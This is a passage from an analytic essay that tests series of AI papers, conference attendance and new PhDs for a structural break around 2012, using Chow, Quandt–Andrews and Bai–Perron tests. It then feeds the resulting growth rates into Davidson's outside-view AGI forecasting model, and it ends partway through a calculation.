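Deep learning can't explain it either. Zweben found that the number of students per department who passed their qualifying exams had almost doubled in four years, although fewer people were starting PhDs by the end. The internet boom had recently ended, and he thought the economy was a large part of why students were staying on instead of leaving for jobs.

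Meanwhile, the number of new PhD students fell from 3,131 in autumn 2003 to 2,630 in autumn 2007. Most of those students would have graduated between 2008 and 2012. Zweben (2009), in *2007-2008 Taulbee Survey*, therefore thought that computer science PhDs had peaked and would decline slightly over the next couple of years. The AI series, like Elsevier's paper counts, thus starts near the beginning of a slow period, and growth measured from there exaggerates any effect of deep learning.

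Departments reported 201 PhDs in AI and robotics for 2006–07. That number had also grown by about 20% a year over the previous three years, if the field's share of all computing PhDs was the same at the start. The following year, AI and robotics became the largest specialty, ahead of operating systems and networks. CRA changed its list of specialties in that year's survey and included information schools for the first time, so counts from before and after 2007 are only roughly comparable. For 2008–2011, AI together with robotics and vision averaged 241 PhDs a year, 20% more than in 2006–07.

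Growth was slower when measured over a longer period. In 2006–07, departments knew what 178 of the new AI and robotics PhDs did next. The comparable figure for AI in 2024, including people who were self-employed or unemployed, was about 459, which implies growth of 5.7% a year. The 2024 figure excludes robotics and vision PhDs. If the ratio of those PhDs to AI PhDs was the same as in 2008–2011, growth was about 7.6% a year.

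Both rates are far below the growth rate of conference attendance. From 2010 to 2019, NeurIPS attendance grew by 29% a year and the number of new AI PhDs by 5.5%. Most of the additional NeurIPS attendees can't have been new North American AI PhDs. They probably included current students, people from other countries and researchers who had trained in another subject.

If 42% of the 220,520 American authors and inventors in Zeki's profile data have a PhD, that is about 92,600 people. The Taulbee series has fewer than 3,400 AI PhDs from 2010 to 2024, including those from Canada. Even allowing for missing departments and older graduates, most of the 92,600 must have earned their doctorates abroad or in another specialty.

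AI has also grown by taking a larger share of computing students. The number of new computing PhDs rose from 1,775 in 2007 to 2,198 in 2025, or only 1.2% a year. Fewer departments reported degrees in 2025, and the average number per department grew by about 3.8% a year, so the true growth rate is probably between 1.2% and 3.8%. AI accounted for 12.9% of new PhDs with a known specialty in 2008–2011. In another edition of the survey, the share for AI and machine learning was 28%, according to Inside Higher Ed.

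A student who chooses AI over computer networks adds to AI research effort even if the number of computing students stays the same. But AI's share of students, like arXiv's share of papers, cannot exceed 100%, so from 28% it can rise at most 3.6-fold.

### The move to industry

In 2006–07, 46% of new AI PhDs with known employment joined companies, compared with 55% across all computing specialties. Industry's share of new AI PhDs rose from 49% in 2010 to 77% in 2022. There were 208 more new AI PhDs in 2022 than in 2010. Companies hired 204 more, while academia hired only seven more.

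Academia has since recovered. Stanford HAI attributes all of the growth between 2022 and 2024 to academia, although by its own figures academia gained only 66 of the 80 additional PhDs. The recovery may not last. Industry's share of computing PhDs from American universities fell to 54.8% in 2024 but rose to 61.4% in 2025 among the 63 departments and schools that CRA follows.

Swings of this size also happened before deep learning. According to CRA (2008), the share of all new computing PhDs going into industry fell from 54% in 1997 to 29% in 2003, then returned to 54% by 2007. The move of AI PhDs to companies after 2010 lasted longer. Deep learning is a plausible reason, but the general job market also matters.

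The move affects other measures of research effort because company researchers often have less reason or freedom to publish. In Ding and colleagues' dataset, about 12% of researchers with only company affiliations had stopped publishing since 2018, compared with 6% of everyone else. If the company researchers had stopped at the lower rate, about 1,700 more people, or 2% of the sample, would still have been publishing.

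That is a small loss, but it leaves out people who publish less without stopping. If 40% of a field's researchers work for companies and start publishing half as many papers, the total falls by 20%, even though nobody is doing less research. A count of authors changes less, because someone who goes from four papers a year to one is still counted once.

The dataset also excludes company researchers with fewer than 100 citations, and it ends around 2022. In 2025 companies produced 87 of the 95 AI models that the research organisation Epoch AI classed as notable, according to Stanford HAI, and the developers of the most capable models disclosed the least about how they trained them. Paper and author counts probably miss more of the field's work now than they did in 2012. If so, research effort has grown faster than these counts.

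Laboratory staff numbers would fill part of this gap, but only if companies counted researchers separately from other employees. A company that hires 1,000 people to sell and maintain a chatbot has more staff without doing more research. Some engineers do both research and other work, so companies would also have to decide how much of their time to count as research.

### Effective researchers

A headcount gives a first-year student the same weight as the head of a laboratory. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors adjust for quality by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. They call the result the number of effective researchers. By this measure, research effort in the United States as a whole has grown by 4.3% a year.

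For example, a laboratory that pays 200 researchers an average of $300,000 a year spends $60 million on their pay. If a typical skilled worker earns $150,000, the laboratory has 400 effective researchers, on the assumption that people who earn twice as much contribute twice as much.

That assumption is weak when companies compete for a small number of specialists. If the same 200 people's pay doubles to $600,000 and the skilled wage stays the same, the laboratory's count of effective researchers doubles to 800, although nobody is working harder or better. Dividing total pay by AI researchers' average pay avoids this problem, but it gives 200 again and so no longer adjusts for quality.

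Computing power also makes research effort in AI harder to measure. If the laboratory in the first example also spends $240 million on chips, its total research budget is $300 million, which buys 2,000 effective researchers at the skilled wage. A forecaster who thinks computing power can replace researchers may want to include it. But the computing used to train AI models began to grow much faster around 2010, so a measure that includes spending on chips could show faster growth from then on even if the number of people kept growing at its old rate.

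### Headcounts with a usable baseline

Besides the Taulbee Survey, two counts of AI researchers go back well before 2010. The first is Tang and colleagues' count of authors, which could show a break simply because more researchers started using arXiv. The second uses Google Scholar data, and its estimate of growth is reasonable before 2012 but unreliable afterwards.

The Taulbee Survey is the best of these sources for comparing the two periods, because it covered AI before deep learning and counts new PhDs whether or not they publish. A fair test would combine AI with robotics and vision in every year, follow the same departments throughout, and look for an effect of the ImageNet result starting in about 2017. It would still cover only new researchers from North America. China, which now publishes more AI research than any other country, is missing from both the Taulbee and the Zeki figures,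 so neither can rule out a break in the number of AI researchers worldwide.

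## Testing the series for a break

Growth rates before and after 2012 may differ because of a real change or only because of ordinary variation from year to year. The standard test fits one trend to the whole series, then separate trends to the years before and after the suspected date. If the separate trends improve the fit by much more than chance would explain, the series probably has a break.

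### One trend or two

Let N be the yearly count and t the number of years since the series began. Steady exponential growth is then a straight line in logarithms:

ln N = a + b·t + error

The intercept a sets the starting level, and the growth rate is e^b − 1 per year. Least squares gives the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared errors. This minimum is called the residual sum of squares, or RSS.

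To allow for a break, add a second intercept and a second slope:

ln N = a + b·t + D·(c + d·t) + error

Here D is 0 up to the break and 1 afterwards. If d is zero but c is not, the line shifts to a parallel one, which is a level break. If d is not zero, the growth rate changes from e^b − 1 to e^(b+d) − 1.

The extra coefficients always reduce the RSS, even when nothing has changed. In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow proposed comparing the reduction with the scatter that remains:

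F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / 2] / [RSS₂ / (n − 4)]

RSS₁ is the residual sum of squares for the single trend, RSS₂ is the same sum for the two trends, and n is the number of observations. The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient. The denominator is the remaining scatter divided by the degrees of freedom, which are n − 4 because the two trends have four coefficients. Without a break, F is usually around 1. The p-value is the probability of getting an F at least this large when there is no break. The p-value is correct only if the errors are independent and normally distributed, and if the researcher fixed the date before looking at the data.

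Some researchers let the trend line change slope but not jump, which requires one fewer coefficient. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) fits such a line to yearly publication data from 2015 to 2025, with the change in slope fixed at 2022 because chatbots appeared at the end of that year. It counts a change in slope as a break only if p is below 0.01, and checks whether errors in neighbouring years are correlated.

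### NeurIPS from 2010 to 2019

NeurIPS registrations are the best yearly series for a worked example because they begin before the ImageNet result and have no gaps. The table gives the logarithm of each year's count and the residuals, which are the differences between the data and the fitted lines. The two-trend version splits the series after 2012.

| Year | ln N | Residual, one trend | Residual, two trends |
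|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7.211 | 0.238 | 0.012 |
| 2011 | 7.281 | 0.042 | −0.025 |
| 2012 | 7.424 | −0.081 | 0.012 |
| 2013 | 7.598 | −0.174 | −0.005 |
| 2014 | 7.856 | −0.182 | −0.060 |
| 2015 | 8.256 | −0.048 | 0.027 |
| 2016 | 8.562 | −0.009 | 0.020 |
| 2017 | 8.988 | 0.151 | 0.132 |
| 2018 | 9.065 | −0.039 | −0.104 |
| 2019 | 9.473 | 0.102 | −0.010 |

The single trend has a slope of 0.266, or growth of 30.5% a year, and an RSS of 0.1657. The separate trends have slopes of 0.107 and 0.313, or 11% and 37% a year, and a combined RSS of 0.0341. Therefore:

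F = [(0.1657 − 0.0341) / 2] / [0.0341 / 6] = 0.0658 / 0.00568 = 11.6

With two extra coefficients, the p-value is (1 + 2F/(n − 4)) raised to the power −(n − 4)/2. Here that is (1 + 23.2/6)^−3, or about 0.009. Taken at face value, the test rejects steady growth.

The baseline is very weak, though, because it consists of only three conferences. A line fitted to three points leaves one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter. If the scatter is estimated from the whole series instead, the 95% range for growth before the break is −2% to 27% a year. With ten years of data before the break instead of three, the estimate of the slope would be more than six times as precise. Registration data from the 2000s would therefore help more to settle the question than another ten years of new data.

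Correlated errors are a bigger problem. If NeurIPS gains 500 people one year because it is in a popular city, and most of them come back, the gain carries over into later years and neighbouring errors are no longer independent. The residuals in the last column show no such persistence, but it would be hard to detect in only ten residuals from a model with four fitted coefficients.

If each year's gains carry over completely to the next, comparing yearly growth rates is better than comparing levels. ln N grew by an average of 0.107 a year over the two years to 2012 and 0.293 a year over the next seven. A standard t-test of the difference gives t = 1.87 on seven degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.10). The acceleration is just as large as before, but the two growth rates up to 2012 are too few to rule out chance.

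### Dates chosen after looking

A researcher who charts a series, picks the sharpest bend and tests for a break at that date will find breaks too often. Hansen (1992) explains that the usual p-value is wrong because the researcher used the same data to choose the date. He adds that testing the date of a famous event doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Economists link the oil shock of 1974 to a slowdown in output because a slowdown followed it, so testing for a slowdown in 1974 is partly circular.

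The same worry applies less strongly to 2012. The ImageNet result became famous for what followed, including the field's growth. But image recognition researchers noticed it because of its accuracy, and nobody picked 2012 from a chart of conference attendance. So the date is more independent of the attendance data than 1974 is of the output data, though not completely.

In 1960 another economist, Richard Quandt, suggested calculating F for every possible date and using the largest value. The largest of many F values is more likely to be high by chance, so it needs a higher threshold. Researchers worked out the right thresholds only around 1990, and the procedure is now called the Quandt–Andrews test. It normally excludes break dates in the first and last 15% of the series, where one of the trends would be fitted to very few observations.

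*Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives thresholds for two extra coefficients equivalent to an F of 5.86 at the 5% level and 7.78 at the 1% level. In a large sample with a break date fixed in advance, the thresholds are 3.00 and 4.61. Searching for the break date therefore raises the threshold by 70% to 95%.

Those thresholds assume that there are many observations and that the explanatory variables have no trend, but here the explanatory variable is time itself. Even about 200 observations can be too few. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tested a seven-coefficient model of quarterly American output from 1960 to 2011. The large-sample theory gave a p-value of 0.008. He then simulated many series without a break, found the largest test statistic in each, and counted how often it exceeded the one from the real data. That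 gave a p-value of 0.106.

The NeurIPS series from 2010 to 2019 has five possible break dates if each side must include at least three years. The F statistic is largest for a split after 2012, at 11.6, but it is nearly as large for splits after 2013 (10.8) and 2014 (10.5). It falls to 3.4 after 2015 and 1.7 after 2016. The data favour a break between 2012 and 2014 but are not enough to single out 2012, the ImageNet year.

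A conservative correction for testing multiple dates multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of dates, which gives 0.044. The NeurIPS break is therefore still barely significant at the 5% level, as long as the errors are independent.

Another useful check is to test dates when nothing important happened. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), a study of AI innovation and the public's response to it, split its data at each month of 2022 and compared how much each split improved the fit. Four of the months contained milestones, such as the release of ChatGPT. The best split was in February, a month without a milestone, and ChatGPT's month came eleventh out of twelve. Testing only the ChatGPT date would not have shown how many ordinary months did better.

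### Several breaks, and NeurIPS to 2025

Extending the NeurIPS series to 2025 removes the evidence for a break in 2012. A single trend fitted to all 16 years gives growth of 24% a year and an RSS of 1.151. Splitting the series after 2012 reduces the RSS only to 1.067, and F falls to 0.5. The largest F, 14.7, comes from a split after 2020, when growth slowed from 33% to 12% a year.

The early acceleration is still in the data, but a model with one break can't represent a speed-up followed by a slowdown. The slow later years lower the trend after 2012, so it looks much like the single trend.

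The econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed two methods for finding several breaks. One finds the combination of break dates with the smallest RSS, subject to a minimum number of years between breaks. Trying every combination separately soon becomes impractical, so their algorithm reuses the fits for each stretch of years, which keeps it fast for any number of breaks. The other method finds the best single break, splits the series there, and looks for further breaks in each part.

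On the NeurIPS data, the step-by-step version first finds the slowdown after 2020. It then finds an acceleration after 2013 within the 2010–2020 data, with an F of 10.8 on 2 and 7 degrees of freedom. A split after 2012 fits almost equally well, with an F of 10.7.

The formula for the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra breaks, is:

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + p·ln n

Here p is the number of fitted parameters, and lower scores are better. With 16 observations, each extra parameter adds ln 16, or 2.8 points, to the score. A new break adds three parameters (an intercept, a slope and a date), so it has to lower the first term by more than 8.3 points to be worth including.

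| Model of NeurIPS registrations, 2010–2025 | Growth per year | RSS | Parameters | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trend | 24% | 1.151 | 2 | −36.6 |
| Break after 2020 | 33%, then 12% | 0.334 | 5 | −48.0 |
| Breaks after 2013 and 2020 | 14%, then 40%, then 12% | 0.127 | 8 | −55.2 |

The best model by BIC shows a temporary burst. But it uses eight parameters to describe 16 numbers, and BIC is derived for large samples, so its seven-point lead over the single-break model is not strong evidence.

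The second break might also be an effect of the pandemic. Without 2020 and 2021, when the conference was fully virtual, the estimated growth rates are 11% up to 2012, 37% from 2013 to 2019 and 20% from 2022. The model with two breaks still scores better than one trend or a single break after 2019. Growth therefore slowed even with the virtual years excluded, but it may have settled well above its rate before 2013.

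BIC has the same difficulty with correlated errors as the F-test. Contaldi corrects for it in his arXiv study by replacing the number of observations, n, with n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring errors. With his ρ of 0.21, 100 months count as about 65 independent ones. With a ρ of 0.5, the 16 NeurIPS conferences would count as about five, fewer than the number of parameters in the best model.

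### The longest series of papers and people

The longest series of paper counts is arXiv's yearly total of computer science articles. Its counts for 1995, 1997, 2005, 2011, 2013, 2018, 2019, 2022 and 2025 are enough for a rough test, because a regression doesn't need equally spaced years. A single trend fitted to all nine counts gives growth of 26% a year and a residual sum of squares (RSS) of 0.558. Separate trends for the years up to 2011 and the years after it give growth of 26% and 21% a year, with a combined RSS of 0.420. The F statistic is 0.8 on 2 and 5 degrees of freedom, and the p-value is about 0.49.

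There is no sign that growth sped up, and if anything it slowed. A test on nine points could easily miss a small change, but an increase of more than about eight percentage points in the growth rate would be hard to reconcile with these figures. The main weakness is that much of the growth came from authors adopting arXiv, which could add more growth in the early years, when fewer of them used it. If adoption slowed while research accelerated, the two could cancel out and leave a nearly straight line.

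The longest yearly series on people counts new AI PhDs in North America from 2010 to 2024. Students whom the ImageNet result drew into the field would have begun to graduate around 2017, so the test should place the break at the end of 2016. The number of new PhDs grew 1.8% a year before then and 12.9% a year after. The F statistic is 4.6 on 2 and 11 degrees of freedom (p = 0.036).

A split one year earlier fits far better, with an F of 13.9. Its p-value is still just under 0.01 after being multiplied by ten to account for the ten possible dates. This is the strongest statistical evidence for an acceleration in any of the three series, but the date is too early to reflect students who started because of ImageNet. The baseline is also unusually low, because the number of people starting computing PhDs had fallen in the mid-2000s. The 178 AI graduates of 2017 only matched the number in AI and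 robotics for 2006–07, so a series that began in 2004 might show a fall and a recovery before any new trend.

Elsevier charted its yearly counts of AI papers from 1998 to 2017, a period that would be ideal for a Chow test, but it gave exact figures mainly for growth over whole periods. Research Information reports that growth rose from under 5% a year to over 12% a year after 2012. A presentation of *Artificial Intelligence* gives growth of 5.3% a year over 20 years and output of more than 60,000 papers in 2017.

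The 20-year figure lowers the estimate of growth before 2008. The AI Index's long-run average of 11.4% had suggested growth of about 14% a year in that decade, followed by a slump. If Elsevier's 5.3% covers all 20 years, growth before 2008 was only about 2% a year. If it covers just the 15 years before the pick-up, growth before 2008 was about 5.5% a year. Either way, growth after 2012 was more than twice as fast as at any earlier time in Elsevier's data, which makes a real acceleration more likely.

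The two sources can't be describing the same set of papers. Elsevier's comparison deserves more weight here because it uses one definition throughout. A test on the exact yearly counts would help show whether the trend changed sharply around 2012 or gradually.

### Breaks in countries' shares

Published Chow tests on AI papers concern countries' shares of the total. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, used OpenAlex data, in which a paper with authors in several countries counts as a fraction for each. He fitted a straight line to each country's yearly share, tested every break year from 2004 to 2022, and kept the one with the largest F-statistic. He defined the break year as the first year of the new trend.

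| Country or bloc | Break year | Largest F | Significance level after allowing for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2012 | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| EU27 | 2012 | 28.8 | 0.1% |
| India | 2012 | 11.4 | 1% |
| United States | 2006 | 25.7 | 0.1% |
| Japan | 2006 | 8.8 | 5% |

Hung calculated the last column by simulating 200,000 series of 26 yearly values with no break and recording the largest F in each. Japan's F of 8.8 on 2 and 22 degrees of freedom has a conventional p-value of 0.0016. Once the search for a break year is taken into account, it passes the 5% threshold but not the 1% one, so the conventional p-value is at least six times too small. Even the corrected levels overstate the evidence, because the simulated errors were independent, while real shares are correlated from one year to the next.

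China's share was falling around the time of its 2012 break, which doesn't fit a rise driven by deep learning, even though two other breaks date to the same year. The share rose from 5% in 2000 to a peak in 2009, and was 29% in 2010. It fell to 17% in 2015, then climbed to 36% in 2025. Hung points out that the 2012 break marks the end of China's first expansion, not the start of its present lead.

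Countries' shares of papers can't show whether the total accelerated. If every country's output doubled in a year, the total would double and no share would change. Shares can also change a lot while the total stays on its old trend. China's share fell between 2010 and 2015, but its number of papers would still have risen if the world total grew by more than about 11% a year.

The breaks are not independent, because the shares must add up to 100%. When China's share stops rising, the combined share of everyone else stops falling, so a break in the EU27's share in the same year is partly the same event counted twice. Hung treats the shared date as suggestive, not conclusive. He also notes that only about 51% of the AI publications in OpenAlex record an institution, and the country shares are based only on those.

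He searched for only one break per country because 26 observations are too few to test for more. China's share rose, fell and rose again, so a single break is bound to miss a turning point.

China's early peak helps explain Elsevier's figures. According to a digest of *Artificial Intelligence*, a glut of conferences inflated China's total for 2008–2012, when the country produced about a quarter of the world's AI papers. If the glut peaked around 2009, its end would have held down world growth until 2012 and left a lower base for later years. Some of the jump in growth from 5% to 12% would then be due to the end of China's conference boom. This can't explain the slow growth Elsevier found before 2008.

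Deep learning's share of papers has the same limitation. Klinger and colleagues also charted its yearly changes as three-year moving averages, which make the trend easier to see but spread a sudden change over several years. Averaging also makes neighbouring values more alike, so a Chow test on such data would be unreliable.

To account for changes in the total number of papers, Ahmed and Wahed used other computer science conferences as a comparison when estimating how many papers large technology firms would have at leading AI conferences. Their estimate was close to the actual number before 2012, but the gap then grew to around 180 papers by 2019. A general rise in computer science publishing can't explain this gap, because it would have affected the comparison conferences too.

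The method uses the years before 2012 to construct the estimate, so the close match in those years is partly expected. The speed and size of the later gap are still good evidence of a break in what one group of firms did, but not in the field's total effort, because firms also hired professors away from universities.

### Four rival shapes

A significant F says that one straight line fits badly. It doesn't say that two straight lines are the right replacement. A curve that steepens a little every year will fail the same test, and so will a burst or a logistic curve. The shapes differ in what happens to the growth rate:

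| Shape | Growth rate over time | Data that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Slope break | Steps up and stays up | Ten or more years on each side, with the same coverage |
| Burst | Steps up, then returns to its old value | Yearly counts well after the boom, free of venue limits and AI-written papers |
| Logistic | Falls steadily as the count nears a ceiling | An independent estimate of the ceiling, such as the share of papers that authors post on arXiv |
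| Steady acceleration | Rises a little every year | Long records from before the suspected break |

Adding a t² term to the model allows for steady acceleration. For NeurIPS from 2010 to 2019, this curve has a residual sum of squares (RSS) of 0.076, less than half that of the straight line. A line with one bend, after 2012, has an RSS of 0.044, with growth of 7% before the bend and 35% after. Its BIC is only three points better than the curve's when the date of the bend is counted as a parameter, so these ten years alone don't rule out a smooth curve.

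A steadily accelerating curve can describe a decade of NeurIPS attendance, but not the conference's whole history. It predicts about 220,000 attendees in 2025, more than eight times the real number. It also puts about 41,000 people at the first meeting in Denver in 1987, because a curve whose slope increases steadily must have sloped downwards at some earlier time.

A logistic curve has a growth rate of r(1 − N/K), where N is the count, K is its ceiling and r is the growth rate when the count is tiny. Growth is 90% of r at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% of r at half the ceiling. Because the rate only falls, a logistic curve can't produce the acceleration at NeurIPS after 2012. It fits arXiv better, because growth in computer science there was highest before 2011 and the share of papers that authors post can't exceed 100%. But arXiv's total isn't a pure logistic either, because the number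 of papers available to post keeps rising, and growth picked up again after 2022.

A slope break and a burst are the hardest to tell apart. Both start the same way, and the difference depends on recent years, when the measures are least reliable. NeurIPS attendance grew more slowly after 2019, but the conference also ran short of space, so attendance may exaggerate the slowdown in interest. Paper counts don't have that limit, but since late 2025 they may include much more work done by AI agents.

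Yearly conference registration requests, including those from people who lost registration lotteries, would show how demand has grown since 2018. A yearly count of distinct AI authors from the 1990s onwards, using one definition and one database, would be better. It would cover the years before and after deep learning, and it would count a researcher only once even if they wrote five papers with an AI agent's help.

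### The series side by side

The table gives annual growth rates, with dates where a series covers different years from those in the column heading. Each verdict is on whether the growth rate increased around the deep learning transition.

| Series | Before 2010 | 2010–2015 | After 2015 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, Elsevier | About 2–5.5% (1998–2007, implied) | Under 5% (2008–2012) | Over 12% (2013–2017) | Probable acceleration, but no exact yearly counts to test |
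| Neural network papers, Web of Science | About 10% (around 2005) | Slow around 2010, then rising | About 20% (2018) | Acceleration in one topic; ends too early to tell a burst from a slope break |
| AI publications, OpenAlex | No data | No data before 2013 | 8.8% (2013–2024) | No baseline |
| Computer science articles, arXiv | 18% (1995–2005), 35% (2005–2011) | 32% (2011–2013) | 21% (2013–2025) | No upward break; adoption distorts the trend |
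| Machine learning (cs.LG), arXiv | No data | No data | 58% (2015–2020), 18% (2022–2025) | No baseline; slower since 2020 |
| NeurIPS attendance | About 4–7% (1987–2010, estimated) | 23% | 36% (2015–2019), 12.5% (2019–2025) | Burst most likely; short yearly baseline |
| Large AI conferences combined | Roughly zero (1986–2011) | 21% (2011–2018) | No comparable series | Acceleration, partly a recovery that began before 2012 |
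| New AI PhDs, North America | About 20% (2004–2007, with robotics) | −4.4% | 15% (2015–2024) | Break around 2016, from an unusually low base |
| Google Scholar researchers, by year of first paper | 12% (2002–2008) | 11% (2008–2012) | Unreliable | No acceleration by 2012; untestable afterwards |

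## What the growth of research does to AGI forecasts

The data are consistent with steady growth in research effort, a burst after 2012, or a lasting change in the growth rate. Anyone can rerun Davidson's forecasting model with each of these histories to see how much the forecast changes.

The model is based on a hypothetical person who went into isolation in 1956, the year AI became a field. Each year this person hears how much research and computing power went into AI and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about what AI systems can do. The model gives the probability this person should assign, at the end of 2020, to AGI by the end of 2036. The result is an outside-view prior, a forecast made from base rates and past effort, which a forecaster can adjust after looking at the technology.

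### Learning from failed attempts

The model starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed. Under this rule, something that has failed N times in a row has a 1/(N + 2) chance of succeeding next time. Counting each year from 1956 to 2020 as a failed attempt at AGI gives 64 failures, which implies a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

The 20% is too high because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success on the first attempt. In 1956 the rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly, and a forecaster could have known this before AI research began.

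Davidson keeps Laplace's way of learning from failure but lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt, judged before anyone has tried. His central value for a year of research is 1/300.
- The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower that chance. The name comes from imagining that the forecaster had already seen a few trials before the real ones began.
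- The regime start-time is the date from which failures count. Failures before it should say very little about the chance of success after it.
- The trial definition says what counts as one attempt. It can be a calendar year, a 1% rise in the stock of researcher-years, or a 1% rise in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system.

Write the first-trial probability as 1/γ, the number of virtual successes as v and the number of failed trials as n. The chance that the next trial succeeds is then:

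1 / (γ + n/v)

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 trials fail. The chance of success on the next trial then drops to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, 1/150 with one, and 1/105 with ten. The drop to 1/600 seems too large, because 50 failures in a row are not surprising when each trial had a 1% chance. The drop to 1/105 seems too small for someone who began with little idea of how hard AGI would be. Davidson mostly uses one virtual success and considers 0.5 reasonable too.

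With one virtual success, the chance that the next m trials all fail is a product of fractions:

(γ + n − 1)/(γ + n) × (γ + n)/(γ + n + 1) × … × (γ + n + m − 2)/(γ + n + m − 1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (γ + n − 1)/(γ + n + m − 1). The probability of at least one success is therefore:

P = m / (γ + n + m − 1)

For calendar years, γ is 300, n is 64 and m is 16, the number of years from 2020 to 2036. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then 16/379, or 4.2%. Without the 64 failures it would be 16/315, or 5.1%. The failures lower the forecast by less than one percentage point because a first-trial probability of 1/300 already implies a long wait, with even odds of AGI within 299 years.

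Davidson chose 1/300 by comparing AGI with other ambitious goals. He lists 11 that scientific and engineering fields reached, with a median time of 75 years. The list leaves out goals that nobody reached, so he allows only a 25% chance of AGI in the first century of research, which corresponds to 1/300. Other comparisons give somewhat different values. A notable unsolved conjecture in mathematics has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. He also puts AGI's yearly chance below 1 in 130 based on how rarely technologies transform work and society. He considers all these arguments weak and accepts values from 1/1000 to 1/100.

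### Why the model counts percentages

Counting calendar years as trials leaves out how many people are doing research. Davidson rejects counting each researcher-year as one trial instead. If the stock of researcher-years grows by 11% a year, the 16 years after 2020 will contain 4.3 times as much research as all the years before, so this method would concentrate most of the probability of AGI in a period of about 20 years. When he tried it with Laplace's 50% starting chance, the forecast for 2036 rose from 20% to 71%.

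Such a count also has the odd implication that, as long as the field kept growing exponentially, a forecaster would think AGI just as likely to arrive in the next year whether the field had failed for 100 years or 1,000.

He counts percentage increases instead, and justifies this with a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and negative if they make new ideas harder to find.

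Let R be the stock of researcher-years, which is the sum of L over time. Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over time gives, when φ is below 1:

A = k × R^(1/(1 − φ))

where k is another constant. Every 1% rise in R therefore raises A by the same percentage, however large R already is. If φ is 0.5, for example, the exponent is 2 and each 1% rise in R raises A by about 2%.

The evidence that φ is below 1 comes from research in general. The number of researchers grew exponentially during the twentieth century, but technology kept improving at a roughly constant rate. If φ were 1, the growing number of researchers would have raised that rate.

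The model also assumes that each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, which is harder to support with data. Davidson adopts this assumption because he is unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI will take. A forecaster who thought AGI needed a known quantity of research, such as ten million researcher-years, would have good reason to reject it.

Percentage counting makes each trial more expensive than the last. A field with a stock of 10,000 researcher-years needs 100 more for its next trial, while one with a million needs 10,000. If the stock grows at a steady rate g, the number of trials per year is constant:

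trials per year = ln(1 + g) / ln(1.01)

At 4.3% growth there are 4.2 trials a year, and at 11% there are 10.5.

### Expected and actual growth

The first-trial probability of 1/300 applies to a year, so Davidson uses it to derive a different value for a 1% rise in researcher-years. He chooses the new value so that a field growing at the typical rate for research fields gets the same forecast as it would with yearly trials. The forecast changes only if a field grows faster or slower than that.

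For the typical rate he uses 4.3% a year, the growth in effective researchers (research spending divided by a skilled wage) in the United States between 1930 and 2014. For AI's actual rate he uses 11%, based on counts of peer-reviewed papers. At these rates, one year of AI research contains as many trials as 2.48 years in a typical field:

ln(1.11) / ln(1.043) = 0.1044 / 0.0421 = 2.48

Adjusting for AI's faster growth turns the 64 failed years into 159 and the 16 future years into 39.7. The forecast is then 39.7/(300 + 159 + 39.7 − 1), or about 8%, nearly double the 4.2% without the adjustment.

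The forecast rises less than the number of future trials, because faster growth also adds past failed trials. At 21% growth throughout, the numbers of future trials and past failed trials are both 4.5 times their calendar-year values, but the forecast is only 11%. Even unlimited growth could not raise the forecast above 16/80, or 20%, if it applied equally before and after 2020.

The actual growth rates in Davidson's sources range from 3% to 21% a year, which gives forecasts from 3.2% to 11%. Some of these rates are rough, and two depend on his assumption that there were ten researchers in 1956. One source counted 22,400 people who published AI research in 2019, which implies growth of 13% a year, and another put the worldwide total at 200,000 in 2017, which implies 17%. The 3% rate comes from OECD data on AI publications, which grew by 9% a year from 1980 to 2019 but by only 3% a year over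 the last ten years of that period.

The forecast depends as much on the expected growth rate as on the actual one. Some fields in the same American data grew by up to about 8.6% a year, and small fields may generally grow faster than research as a whole. Using 8.6% as the expected rate lowers the forecast from 8% to 5.1%, which removes most of the increase over the forecast based on calendar years.

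One of the two rates also measures spending, while the other counts papers. Using papers for both would be fairer. If the typical rate is Bornmann and colleagues' 5.1% for science as a whole, the forecast is 7.2%, so the mismatch probably makes little difference.

Davidson's overall estimate also includes trials based on computing power. He gives an initial weight of 30% to each of the three trial definitions and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, then adjusts the weights for the failure to build AGI by 2020. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a low estimate of 1% and a high estimate of 18%. For comparison, in July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus listed a forecast of October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert date of 2050 for AGI, under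 a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives before 2100.

His figures are also out of date because some of the 16 years have passed. He calculated in advance that his central estimate would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. The calculations below are still made as of 2020 so that they can be compared with his.

### Putting a break into the model

Suppose that the number of AI researchers grew by 11% a year until 2020 and grows by 21% a year afterwards. The total stock of researcher-years would take years to reach the new growth rate. If it reached that rate immediately, it would grow 21-fold by 2036 and the forecast would be about 14%.

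If the flow has been growing steadily at 11%, the growth of the stock between 2020 and 2036 is:

1 + [ln(1.11)/ln(1.21)] × (1.21^16 − 1) = 12.0

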